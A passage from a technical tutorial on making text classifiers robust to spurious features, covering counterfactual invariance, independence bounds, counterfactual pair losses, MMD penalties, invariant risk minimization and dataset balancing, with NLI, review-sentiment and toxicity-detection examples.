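| Y = A, with A correlated with S | The dish, when they prefer pizza (α = 0.6) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
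| Y = A xor S, with P(A = 1) = 0.5 | Negation, when positive and negative adjectives are equally common | Fails | Holds | Holds, with φ = A xor S |
| Y = A xor S, with P(A = 1) = 0.7 | Negation, when 70% of adjectives are positive | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When reviewers prefer pizza, a representation that contains only the verdict is enough to label every sentence correctly, but it correlates with the dish because the verdict does. If 70% of adjectives are positive, then 70% of sentences without a negation are positive, compared with 30% of sentences with one, so negation both affects the label and predicts it.

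In the training data of the NLI experiments, "!!" predicts "neutral", so it belongs in the same row as the pizza-lovers. If the marks occur at random in deployment, it belongs in the top row. Whether independence holds for a feature can therefore depend on the dataset. Invariance is unaffected, because the meaning of the hypotheses has not changed. Negation in NLI is closest to the bottom row, where all three assumptions fail, although NLI has three labels and many negations do not simply reverse the label.

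### Independent of the feature, yet sensitive to it

When the adjectives are equally common, φ = A xor S is 1 for half of the sentences with a negation and half of those without, so a probe given only φ cannot predict S better than chance. But adding or removing a negation always changes φ. A classifier built on this φ would pass a test of statistical independence from S even though every prediction depended on S.

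Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same construction, a binary feature combined with a fair coin by xor, and ask how much independence can reveal about sensitivity in general. Suppose that a prediction and a feature are both binary and that nothing confounds them. Each text then belongs to one of four types:

- the prediction is 0 whatever the feature
- the prediction is 1 whatever the feature
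- the prediction equals the feature
- the prediction is the opposite of the feature

Independence requires equal numbers of texts whose prediction equals the feature and texts whose prediction is its opposite, but it does not limit how many of each there are. If half of the predictions are 1, the share of texts whose prediction would flip if the feature changed can be anything from 0 to 100%, and the data on predictions and features would look the same. Unbalanced predictions do limit this share. If 90% of them are 0, each of these two types of text can make up at most 10% of the total, so at most 20% of predictions can flip.

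Fawkes and Evans prove that a counterfactually invariant prediction is independent of the feature once we hold fixed a suitable set of other variables, such as the confounder. In the medical records example, this means comparing records within one hospital. A dependence that remains after the right adjustment can therefore refute invariance, although the absence of one doesn't establish it. The right adjustment depends on how the correlation arose, which is why Veitch and colleagues match their training penalties to the causal structure.

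Such an exact cancellation is probably rare in natural data, but a developer who balances negation against the labels creates it on purpose. If a classifier then labels every text correctly, its predictions are independent of negation because the labels are, but they still change when somebody deletes a "not" that determines the label. The independence therefore does not imply that the classifier is insensitive to negation, and we would not want it to be insensitive to a necessary feature.

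### Why the representation assumption needs independence

In the table, the representation assumption holds in exactly the rows where independence does. If the text determines the label and the label is independent of S, then the representation φ(X) = Y meets both conditions. The converse needs a short proof, which works even under a weaker reading of "still serves the task".

Suppose only that S adds nothing about the label once we know the representation, written Y ⊥ S | φ. A representation that determines the label satisfies this automatically, and so do many that leave some uncertainty. Suppose also that φ ⊥ S. Then

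P(Y = y | S = s) = Σ_φ P(Y = y | φ, S = s) · P(φ | S = s)

= Σ_φ P(Y = y | φ) · P(φ | S = s), because Y ⊥ S | φ

= Σ_φ P(Y = y | φ) · P(φ), because φ ⊥ S

= P(Y = y).

The result no longer contains s, so Y ⊥ S. (For a representation made of continuous numbers, an integral replaces the sum.)

Therefore, if the label correlates with the feature, no representation can be independent of the feature and also contain all the information the feature carries about the label. This holds even for irrelevant features. If reviewers prefer pizza, for example, the verdict is a clue to the dish, so removing every trace of the dish also removes part of the verdict. No erasure method can avoid this, because the proof does not depend on how φ is computed.

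Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same incompatibility in the fairness setting, where S is a person's group and φ is a risk score. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no score can have the same distribution in both groups if people with equal scores also have equal chances of the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

### What forced independence costs

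We can also put a number on the loss. Let p₁ be the share of positive labels among texts with the feature and p₀ the share among texts without it. If the predictions are independent of the feature, the classifier labels the same share q positive in both groups. Where the true share is p₁ and the predicted share is q, the classifier must have mislabelled at least |p₁ − q| of the group. The same goes for p₀, so

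error(S = 1) + error(S = 0) ≥ |p₁ − q| + |p₀ − q| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for any classifier, regardless of how it is trained. They also showed that the bound is tight, meaning some classifiers reach it.

For the reviewers who prefer pizza, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so under independence the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60%. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 30%. One way to reach that minimum is to label half of each group positive, which means labeling three in eight of the positive pizza reviews negative and three in eight of the negative sushi reviews positive. A classifier that uses the linking phrase and the adjective makes no errors on the same reviews, and it satisfies invariance because its prediction never changes when somebody swaps the dish.

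When the groups differ in size, the overall error can be low even if the error in the smaller group is high, as Zhao and Gordon warn. If nine reviews in ten were about pizza, the classifier could label 80% of each group positive, get every pizza review right and mislabel 60% of the sushi reviews, for an overall error of only 6%. For any classifier that labels the same share of each group positive, the overall error is at least the gap |p₁ − p₀| times the smaller group's share of the reviews.

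In the "!!" data, a quarter of the training examples have the marks, and 90% of those are neutral. If a third of all examples are neutral, then about 14% of the examples without the marks are neutral. The gap is about 76 percentage points, so the bound implies that a classifier whose "neutral" predictions are independent of "!!" must mislabel at least about 19% of the biased training set. A perfect NLI classifier that ignores punctuation mislabels none of it, but its "neutral" predictions correlate strongly with the marks because the correct labels do. A test for independence would therefore reject the classifier that the developer wants. When the marks occur at random, the gap and the bound are both zero.

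Developers might settle for predictions that are nearly independent of the feature. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound for that case too. Let the signal in a group be the share of its positive texts that the classifier labels positive, minus the share of its negative texts that it labels positive. A perfect classifier has a signal of 1 and a useless one has 0. Let ε be the difference between the groups in the share of positive predictions. Let ρ be the larger of two other differences between the groups, one in the share of positive texts labelled positive and one in the share of negative texts labelled positive. Then, in each group,

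signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₁ − p₀|.

With a gap of 0.6, a signal of 0.9 requires ε + ρ to be at least 0.54. The perfect classifier has ε = 0.6 and ρ = 0, so it lies on the bound. If ε and ρ are both 0, the signal is zero and the classifier has learned nothing about the label. So unless the label and the feature are independent, a classifier that has learned something about the label cannot make predictions that are both independent of the feature and equally accurate on each label with and without it.

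Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder to hide group membership, using data on income and reoffending. Most of them fell well below the bound, so they lost more signal than the bound requires. The data were tables of personal data rather than text, but the bound applies to any kind of input.

### When the recorded labels contain errors

The four-case table assumes that the core features determine the label. But recorded labels are sometimes wrong, and a feature can carry information about the errors. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built such a case from film plots that a classifier has to sort into thrillers and romances. They made 20% of the labels wrong and inserted tokens associated with one genre or the other. The tokens agreed with the recorded label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other,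 for an average of 80%.

Suppose that a plot is plainly a romance and the token also points to romance. The recorded label is then "romance" with probability

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

If the token points to thriller instead, the probability is 0.5. So p(y|x) changes with the token if y is the recorded label, even though inserting a token never turned a romance into a thriller. The invariance assumption holds for the correct label but not the recorded one. Testing the assumption by fitting a model to the recorded labels would lead to the wrong conclusion that the genre depends on the token. Relabelling edited plots would avoid this error.

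Ordinary training on these plots gave an accuracy of 81.2% on data like the training data and 14.7% when every token pointed to the wrong label. Grunenwald and colleagues got 79.0% and 72.8% with invariant risk minimization, which uses the difference between the two halves to detect the unreliable token. Giving up the token lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points where the token was informative and raised it by 58 where the token was misleading. The test is extreme, and the researchers trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model (DistilBERT), so the figures may not apply to a fully trained classifier.

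They also tried a more natural feature, inserting Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the label and 57.4% when it disagreed. A strong penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on the original reviews, without inserted names, fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

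An actor's name rarely affects whether a review is positive, so ignoring the inserted names should have barely reduced accuracy on those reviews. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the fixed language model had already learned to associate the two actors with good and bad films, so the final layer could not discount the names without also discounting some opinion words. A drop in accuracy after a remedy is therefore weak evidence that the label depends on the feature.

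## Training predictions not to change with the feature

If a developer can edit texts, the invariance assumption leads directly to a training objective. For each training text x, a person or a program makes a version x′ in which only the feature differs. Training then minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ d(f(x), f(x′)).

ℓ is the ordinary task loss, which is large when the classifier gives the recorded label a low probability, and d is a distance between two predictions. The developer chooses the weight λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger λ penalizes the classifier more for giving x and x′ different predictions.

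A program can make the pairs for "!!" by adding the marks to hypotheses that lack them and deleting them from the rest. Nobody has to label x′, because the penalty compares only predictions. In the biased NLI data, predicting "neutral" whenever the marks appear still lowers the task loss but now raises the penalty, while relying on the meaning of the two sentences lowers the task loss without raising the penalty.

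### Pairs with different correct labels

The penalty is harmful when x and x′ have different correct labels. Suppose the training data contain both versions, one labelled positive and the other negative, and d is the absolute difference between their log-odds. If the classifier can set the two predictions freely and the penalty counts the pair once, the objective is smallest when the classifier gives each text's correct label a probability of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1 this probability is 0.9. At λ = 0.5 and above, it is 0.5 for both texts, so the classifier no longer distinguishes them.

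Usually only x has a label, so nothing in the objective counteracts the penalty. For example, given the premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum, the classifier can reduce both the loss on x and the penalty to almost nothing by labeling both "The differential will not grow" and "The differential will grow" as contradictions. Joshi and colleagues estimated that the probability of necessity for negation was 0.8. At that rate, a classifier that was right about the original contradictions and never changed its prediction would be wrong about roughly four in five of the edited versions.

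With word overlap, the harm from the penalty depends on which replacements the developer uses. A developer could keep only the pairs where the edit doesn't change the label, such as "The actor paid the doctor" and "An actor paid the doctor". The penalty is then safe, but it trains the classifier to ignore the choice of article, which has little to do with the overlap shortcut. It doesn't train the classifier to respond to who paid whom, which the classifier must do to give up that shortcut.

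### Identity terms in toxicity labelling

Identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", are an example of a feature that is irrelevant in most texts but not all. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make people leave a discussion. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, because words like "gay" are common in the toxic comments it was trained on.

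They used the pair loss with the absolute difference in log-odds as the distance. The log-odds of those two sentences are about +3.9 and −3.9, so the pair alone would add 7.8λ to the objective. They compared this loss with two simpler remedies. One replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and the other adds edited comments, labeled the same as the originals, to the training data.

The training data were 160,000 Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled. Garg and colleagues used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others. They then swapped terms in short comments from another forum and measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity:

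| Training method | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Edited comments added | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Pair loss, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Pair loss, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Pair loss, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The pair loss almost removed sensitivity to the terms it covered, but it reduced sensitivity to the held-out terms by at most a sixth. A developer who forgets a term therefore gets little protection for it. Adding edited comments was much less effective than penalising the difference directly.

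A near-zero change in the prediction is desirable for non-toxic comments, but not for all toxic ones. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. The invariance assumption fails for these pairs, and a classifier that treats the two sentences alike either misses the insult or flags a harmless remark.

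Among the toxic comments with identity terms, the classifier with λ = 5 missed 83 that the ordinary one had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 and none of the 20 had an asymmetric counterfactual. In many of the other 56, the ordinary classifier was probably right only because it associated the identity term with toxicity. These differences were not visible in the overall measure of performance, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, which was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

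Since asymmetric pairs should be rarer among non-toxic comments, Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to those comments. This made little difference: with λ = 1, the average change on toxic comments was still only 0.029. The restricted penalty had made the word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network, more similar for different identity terms. The average similarity between two identity terms' vectors was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.81 with the restricted penalty at λ = 5, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Because the network stored terms such as "gay" and "straight" as nearly the same word, it could not tell them apart in insults either.

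This suggests that applying the pair loss to negation only where it is harmless, for instance inside quotations, may make the classifier ignore negation everywhere. Garg and colleagues used small convolutional networks, though, and a language model that adjusts each word's representation to its context might better distinguish harmless negation from negation that matters.

Restricting the penalty by label also fails to exclude some asymmetric pairs. A harmless comment that mentions "black power" is likely to become toxic if a program substitutes "white power". Garg and colleagues suggest leaving such pairs out, but someone has to identify them first. The researchers expect the right pairs to exclude to vary with the task and the culture of its users.

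### Edits that change more than the feature

Even when the label does not depend on the feature, editing the feature may change something else that the label does depend on. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" produces "Jews go to church", which is a different kind of claim, while the natural counterpart would be "Jews go to temple". Many identity terms also have other meanings, so a program that replaces "straight" everywhere will turn "a straight line" into nonsense. The penalty then trains the classifier to treat a sensible comment and a meaningless one alike. Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to comments of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), partly because substitutions in short texts are more likely to make sense.

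The opposite error is an edit that leaves part of the feature in the text. Replacing the word "Titanic" in a review does not remove mentions of the ship, the iceberg or the director, so a classifier can be invariant to the title and still identify the film from these other details. The pair loss enforces invariance only to the edits used in training, so a low penalty at the end of training is evidence of invariance only to those edits.

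### Training without pairs

For many features, nobody can make the edits reliably. It is hard to say how a clothing review would read if its writer had felt differently about the shoes and nothing else had changed. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a property that a counterfactually invariant classifier must have on ordinary data, where each text appears in only one version. Their method requires the value of the feature S, or of a proxy for it, for every training text. A star rating, for example, can be a proxy for sentiment.

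They first divide the text X into three parts. Suppose the label is whether readers found a product review helpful, and S is the review's sentiment.

- Sentiment does not affect the first part, though this part may affect helpfulness. An example is the information that the shoes run half a size small.
- Sentiment may affect the second part, but this part does not affect helpfulness, as with a cheerful adjective that no reader cares about.
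- Sentiment affects the third part, which in turn affects helpfulness. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful.

Nobody has to identify these parts in an actual review, since the division serves only the proof. Veitch and colleagues show that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on nothing but the part that S does not affect. Call this part K, for "kept". Any statistical independence between K and S must then hold between the predictions and S as well. Which independence that is depends on how the data came about:

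| How the data came about | Example | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the text | A reviewer decides on a star rating and writes the review to explain it | f(X) ⊥ S ∣ Y |
| The text affects the label, and S and Y may have a common cause but selection plays no role | Readers vote on whether a review was helpful | f(X) ⊥ S |
| The text affects the label, selection links S and Y without any common cause, and the association is purely spurious | An archive discards most unhelpful reviews unless they are positive | f(X) ⊥ S ∣ Y |

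"Purely spurious" means that once we know K and S, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Fairness researchers call f(X) ⊥ S demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ S | Y equalised odds.

The example of reviewers who prefer pizza shows why the label matters when it affects the text. If a classifier uses only the verdict, it labels 80% of the pizza reviews and 20% of the sushi reviews positive, so its predictions vary with the dish. Among the positive reviews alone, it labels every review positive, so its predictions no longer vary with the dish.

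The reverse holds for helpfulness votes. Suppose half of all reviews are about books, and 80% of book reviews and 20% of other reviews are positive. Half of the reviews are detailed, regardless of product and sentiment. Readers mark every book review and every detailed review of other products as helpful, and no others. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews predicts it for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as f(X) ⊥ S requires. But among the helpful reviews, 56% of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 83% of the negative ones, because a negative review is less likely to be about a book and so more likely to have been marked helpful for its detail. The classifier therefore violates f(X) ⊥ S | Y.

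### The two penalties

To turn these conditions into a training objective, Veitch and colleagues measure how far apart two sets of predictions are. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar predictions are within each set with how similar they are across the sets. For a similarity function k, with a and a′ drawn from one distribution P and b and b′ from another distribution Q,

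MMD²(P, Q) = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b).

With a suitable similarity function, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When S takes the values 0 and 1, the penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1) )

conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = y) ).

The marginal penalty is zero when f(X) ⊥ S, and the conditional penalty is zero when f(X) ⊥ S | Y. To train with one of these penalties, a developer estimates it from each batch of examples, multiplies it by λ, and adds it to the task loss.

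This can be difficult when a combination of feature and label is rare, because each batch may contain few examples of it. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024. About 0.7% of MultiNLI's training examples are entailments with one of the four usual negation words, so a batch of that size would contain seven or eight on average. The problem is worse for word overlap, where only 261 training examples contradict the shortcut. Most batches would contain one or none, leaving almost nothing to compare when computing the penalty. A looser definition of high overlap, a larger batch or deliberate oversampling would help.

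### Why a low penalty does not guarantee invariance

Every counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies the condition for its kind of data, but other classifiers may satisfy it too, because the penalties compare distributions, while counterfactual invariance is a requirement on each text. For example, the xor classifier has a marginal penalty of zero even though all of its predictions depend on negation.

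Veitch and colleagues add that the training data may lack some values of S, so training does not constrain how the classifier handles them. The causal model may also omit a common cause of S and the text, whose influence can mask the effect of S on the predictions. They regard the gap as a basic limit of data without edited pairs. The pair loss avoids this weakness because it compares individual texts, but it needs the edits.

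### Experiments on product reviews

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalties reduce sensitivity in practice. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, then tested it on edited reviews it had not seen in training.

In one experiment, they created an irrelevant feature by randomly attaching one of two suffixes to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. (The main text names "the" and "a" as the marked words, and the appendix "and" and "the".) The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They resampled the reviews so that the suffix and the label matched only 30% of the time, which made the suffix useful for predicting the label, and trained on 13,315 of them. Then they swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed.

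Reviewers write a text to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty is the right one here. It reduced the share of changed labels to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy, while the marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities less sensitive, but accuracy on the original reviews was then very low. A test of invariance means little without a measure of accuracy, because a classifier that gives every review nearly the same score would also pass.

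Other experiments used sentiment as the feature, counting reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For data in which the text affects the label, Veitch and colleagues predicted whether a review had received many helpfulness votes. They set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones counted as helpful. The thresholds imitate a confounder because they tie the label to sentiment in a way that may not hold in other datasets. For data in which the label affects the text, they predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and selected reviews to produce an equally strong association between the tag and sentiment.

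To test these classifiers, they swapped positive and negative adjectives from fixed lists. This edit is cruder than changing a suffix because it ignores context. For example, replacing "great" with a negative adjective turns "not great" into something like "not awful", which makes the sentiment more positive instead of more negative. The results still matched the theory. The marginal penalty lowered sensitivity in the helpfulness data, and the conditional penalty lowered it in the clothing data.

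They also varied the association in the test data. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell steeply as the association moved away from its value in training. When predicting helpfulness, their accuracy was below chance when 80% of the positive reviews were helpful instead of 30%. Classifiers with the matching penalty lost less accuracy. As expected, they were somewhat less accurate than ordinary classifiers when the association was the same as in training, because they no longer used a clue that works there.

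### How the wrong penalty increases sensitivity

On the clothing data, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swapped adjectives than ordinary training did. Veitch and colleagues call this strange, but a small calculation suggests an explanation.

In the training data, 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative reviews are about clothing. A classifier that recognises clothing perfectly, and gives clothing reviews a score of 1 and all others 0, ignores sentiment. It still incurs the marginal penalty, because its average score is 0.3 for positive reviews and 0.7 for negative ones. The classifier can make these averages equal by adding 0.4 to the score of every positive review, but the penalty has then trained it to use sentiment, and changing a review's sentiment changes its score by 0.4.

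The MMD compares whole distributions, not only averages, so the best compromise is more complicated than adding a constant, but it can involve the same kind of compensation. The classifier can also satisfy the marginal penalty by discarding information about the label, which increases its error, as the bound on the error of predictions independent of the feature implies. Both results are bad for a developer who wanted the classifier to ignore sentiment, and the developer could not detect either one from a falling penalty during training.

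### Why the conditional penalty helps with negation

Veitch and colleagues also applied their penalties to MNLI, with S recording whether the second sentence contained one of a small set of negation words. Crowd workers received a label and wrote the second sentence to fit it, so the label affects the text and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. It clearly raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and feature that the classifier handles worst, and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When λ was too large, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

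The conditional penalty is meant to make classifiers ignore a feature, but it also helps when the label depends on that feature, because it compares examples that share a label. It compares entailments that contain a negation word with entailments that do not, and does the same for the other two labels. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives "entailment" an average probability of 0.9 for entailments without a negation word but only 0.6 for entailments with one. The penalty pushes these averages together, which discourages the classifier from answering "contradiction" whenever "no" or "never" appears.

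The conditional penalty compares predictions only among examples with the same label, so it does not push the classifier to give a sentence the same label with and without its "not". If deleting the word turns a contradiction into an entailment, the penalty never compares the two versions. A perfect NLI classifier changes its prediction after every such deletion, yet its conditional penalty is zero because its predictions within each label are all the same. Its marginal penalty is above zero because contradictions are more common among hypotheses with a negation word, so the distribution of correct predictions differs between hypotheses with and without one.

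The causal model leads to the same conclusion. Veitch and colleagues treat the negation words as a proxy for whether the writer intended to use negation. In their model the label comes before the text, so changing this intention does not change the label. A worker who had to write a contradiction but did not intend to use negation might have written "The differential will stay flat", and a classifier should treat that hypothesis like the one with "not". But the invariance assumption concerns deleting "not" and keeping the other words.

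The gain on MNLI is thus evidence that a penalty within each label can reduce the overuse of a necessary feature. It is not evidence that negation is irrelevant, or that the trained classifier ignores it. The pair loss, with pairs made by deleting "not", trains the classifier to make the same prediction with and without the word, so it penalizes necessary uses of negation as well as overuse.

### Invariance and the worst case

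Veitch and colleagues prove a theorem that connects invariance to accuracy on new data. It covers domains that share a causal structure and the overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links S to Y. When the label affects the text, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss in training also has the lowest loss of all invariant classifiers in every such domain. When the text affects the label, the same result holds under additional conditions.

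This comparison covers only invariant classifiers, and a classifier that uses the feature may do better. They judge classifiers by worst-case loss, meaning the loss in the domain where the classifier does worst. They prove that the best invariant classifier need not have the lowest worst-case loss of all classifiers, using a counterexample in which X is 1 when both the label and the feature are 1, and 0 otherwise.

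To make the example concrete, suppose that the texts are film reviews, that S is the genre, and that the word "hilarious" appears in every positive review of a comedy and in no other review. Suppose also that a text contains no other information. If a positively reviewed comedy had been a horror film, its review would not contain the word. A classifier that is invariant to genre therefore can't use the word, and has to give every review the same probability of being positive. But a review containing "hilarious" is positive in every domain, however often comedies get good reviews there. A classifier that uses the word when it appears, and otherwise predicts the same probability as the invariant classifier, does better in every domain that has a positive review of a comedy.

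Requiring invariance also rules out composite features such as "not good" if S is a word that an editor can delete. A classifier whose prediction must stay the same when "not" is deleted cannot use the phrase, even if the phrase indicates a negative review on every site.

Making predictions invariant to a feature gives the best worst-case performance if the feature's association with the label is purely spurious and each value of the feature occurs with more than one label. The feature then provides no information about the label that holds across domains, so a classifier that performs better by using it in one domain will perform worse in another where the association is reversed. These conditions fit "!!" well, but not a feature that combines with the rest of the text to determine the label.

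Another limitation, which Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, is their assumption that K, the part of the text that S does not affect, has no common cause with S. For example, if people who write about pizza also tend to write longer sentences, sentence length will correlate with the dish even though the dish doesn't affect it, and the penalty will discourage the classifier from using sentence length too.

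### No single condition suits every dataset

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single condition is always safe to enforce, so a developer cannot use one to avoid the causal questions. They consider features that correlate with the label because the label affects them, because the two have a common cause, or because of selection. When the label affects S or selection links the two, the core features are independent of S within each label, but not overall. When S and the label have a common cause, as in the case of the detailed reviews, the core features are independent of S overall, but not within each label. No statement of independence among the core features, S and Y holds in all three cases, so any training method that always enforces the same one will fail on some dataset, even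 with a single spurious feature.

When the data come from several sources, the sources can also differ in their core features. For example, one hospital may see more women than another. A condition that ignores the source is then wrong even if it treats the label correctly, so the comparison has to be made within each source.

Kaur and colleagues tested this with photographs of toys in which the lighting correlated with the type of toy. The correct condition, which compares lighting conditions within each label and each source, gave 85.4% accuracy on unseen data. Comparing within the label only gave 79.7%, within the source only 76.2%, and with neither restriction 72.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so even the wrong conditions helped when λ was well chosen. However, they were more sensitive to λ than the correct condition, and raising it could push their accuracy below 40%. The researchers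 chose λ using validation data that resembled the test data, which a developer would not have if the deployment conditions were unknown.

These experiments used only images, but the theorem does not depend on the kind of input. A developer generally cannot tell from the data alone which condition is right. Kaur and colleagues show that the three origins of a correlation can be distinguished from data only under special circumstances. Otherwise, somebody must know how the dataset was made. This is easy in the running case, where the experimenters placed "!!" according to the label. Crowd workers also wrote hypotheses to match a label, so the conditional penalty is appropriate in both cases. If readers labeled a collection of comments after they were written, the developer also has to find out whether a common cause or the selection of comments produced the correlation.

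### Training across data sources

Invariant risk minimization compares data sources, so it needs neither edited pairs nor a record of the feature. Its requirement that one final classifier w be the best for every source is hard to enforce directly. With Rₑ for the loss on source e, the practical version fixes w at 1 and looks for the representation Φ that minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

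The gradient is large when scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss on a source, which happens if Φ includes a clue more reliable in some sources than in others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that this simplified form can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems.

Dranker, He and Belinkov tested invariant risk minimization on NLI in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, and found that its advantage over ordinary training shrank as the data became more realistic. Their toy task used single letters as premises and hypotheses, with a misleading letter added. When the added letter pointed to the wrong answer in every test example, ordinary training scored 0% and invariant risk minimization 100%. They then trained BERT on SNLI with an added token that matched the correct label in 70% of the examples from one source and 90% from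 the other. When the token was always wrong, ordinary training scored 79.2% and invariant risk minimization 83.5%, which recovered a little under half of the loss relative to the 88.9% scored by a BERT trained without the tokens. With natural biases such as word overlap, the gains were also small, and they varied with the random starting point of training. Ordinary training did better when the bias was weak or rare, or when the training set was small.

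The sources must also differ in how strongly the label influences the spurious features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model with Gaussian data that if this influence is equal in every source, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant part. For example, MultiNLI's texts come from several genres, but if crowd workers overused negation to the same extent in all of them, treating the genres as sources would not reveal the habit. Dranker and her co-authors avoided the problem by constructing their sources. They trained a model on the biased feature alone, used it to sort the examples by whether the bias pointed to the correct label, and mixed the resulting groups in different proportions.

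Even when sources differ enough to identify the invariant part, there may be no efficient way to find it. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant part from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume is intractable. This result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, so it does not show that text classification is this hard.

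They advise measuring, before training, how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between sources, and collecting more varied sources if it hardly varies. Their experiments on images support this only in part. On coloured digits, replacing uniform sources with varied ones raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for invariant risk minimization and from 54% to 76% for ordinary training, so it helped both methods about equally.

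## Making the label independent of the feature in the training data

To balance the training data, a developer drops, repeats or reweights examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. This leaves the training objective unchanged and requires neither edited texts nor several data sources. The method relies on the independence assumption, so the developer has to find out which features predict the label in the training data and decide which of them should not.

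### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues argue that no single feature should predict the label in a language understanding task, because the meaning of a text depends on how its parts combine, and a reader can infer little about the whole from any one part. If most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, the pattern reflects how reviewers use the word, but a classifier can exploit it without understanding any review.

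Gardner et al. (2021) call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. They observe that people who work on NLI already find it troubling when a single word such as "cat", "sleeping" or even "not" helps predict the label.

Real datasets deviate from this standard because people collect them. The paper models the bias as follows. A collector draws an example from an unbiased source, in which the competency assumption holds. If the example contains the word xᵢ and has the label 0, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Half of the draws that contain the word have the label 1, and the collector keeps them all. The other half have the label 0, and the collector keeps a share 1 − r of them. Among the examples with the word that end up in the dataset, the share with the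 label 1 is therefore

p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r = 0, two thirds when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome looks much like what crowd workers would produce by drawing and rejecting examples, not that they work this way.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share depends on r, not on the size of the dataset. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out. It does not remove habits that all annotators pick up from the same instructions, such as the SNLI guidelines, which include an example about animals outdoors.

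### Testing every word

To find the words that break the competency assumption, one can compare the observed share p̂ of a label among the n occurrences of a word with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Chance alone would rarely give any one word a large z, but when many thousands of words are tested, some will have one by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. A word then counts as an artifact only if its z exceeds about 4.96.

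We can work out how often a word must occur before the test reveals a bias of r = 0.5. With two labels, the expected share is 2/3, which is 1/6 above p₀. Setting z to 4.96 gives √n = 3 × 4.96, so n is about 220. At that number the observed share is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 380 occurrences. The second figure depends on how much p̂ varies when there is a bias. Its variance is

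(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n),

by the usual formula for a proportion. The paper prints this with the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, which makes the variance four times too small at r = 0. The test itself uses p₀(1 − p₀)/n and is unaffected.

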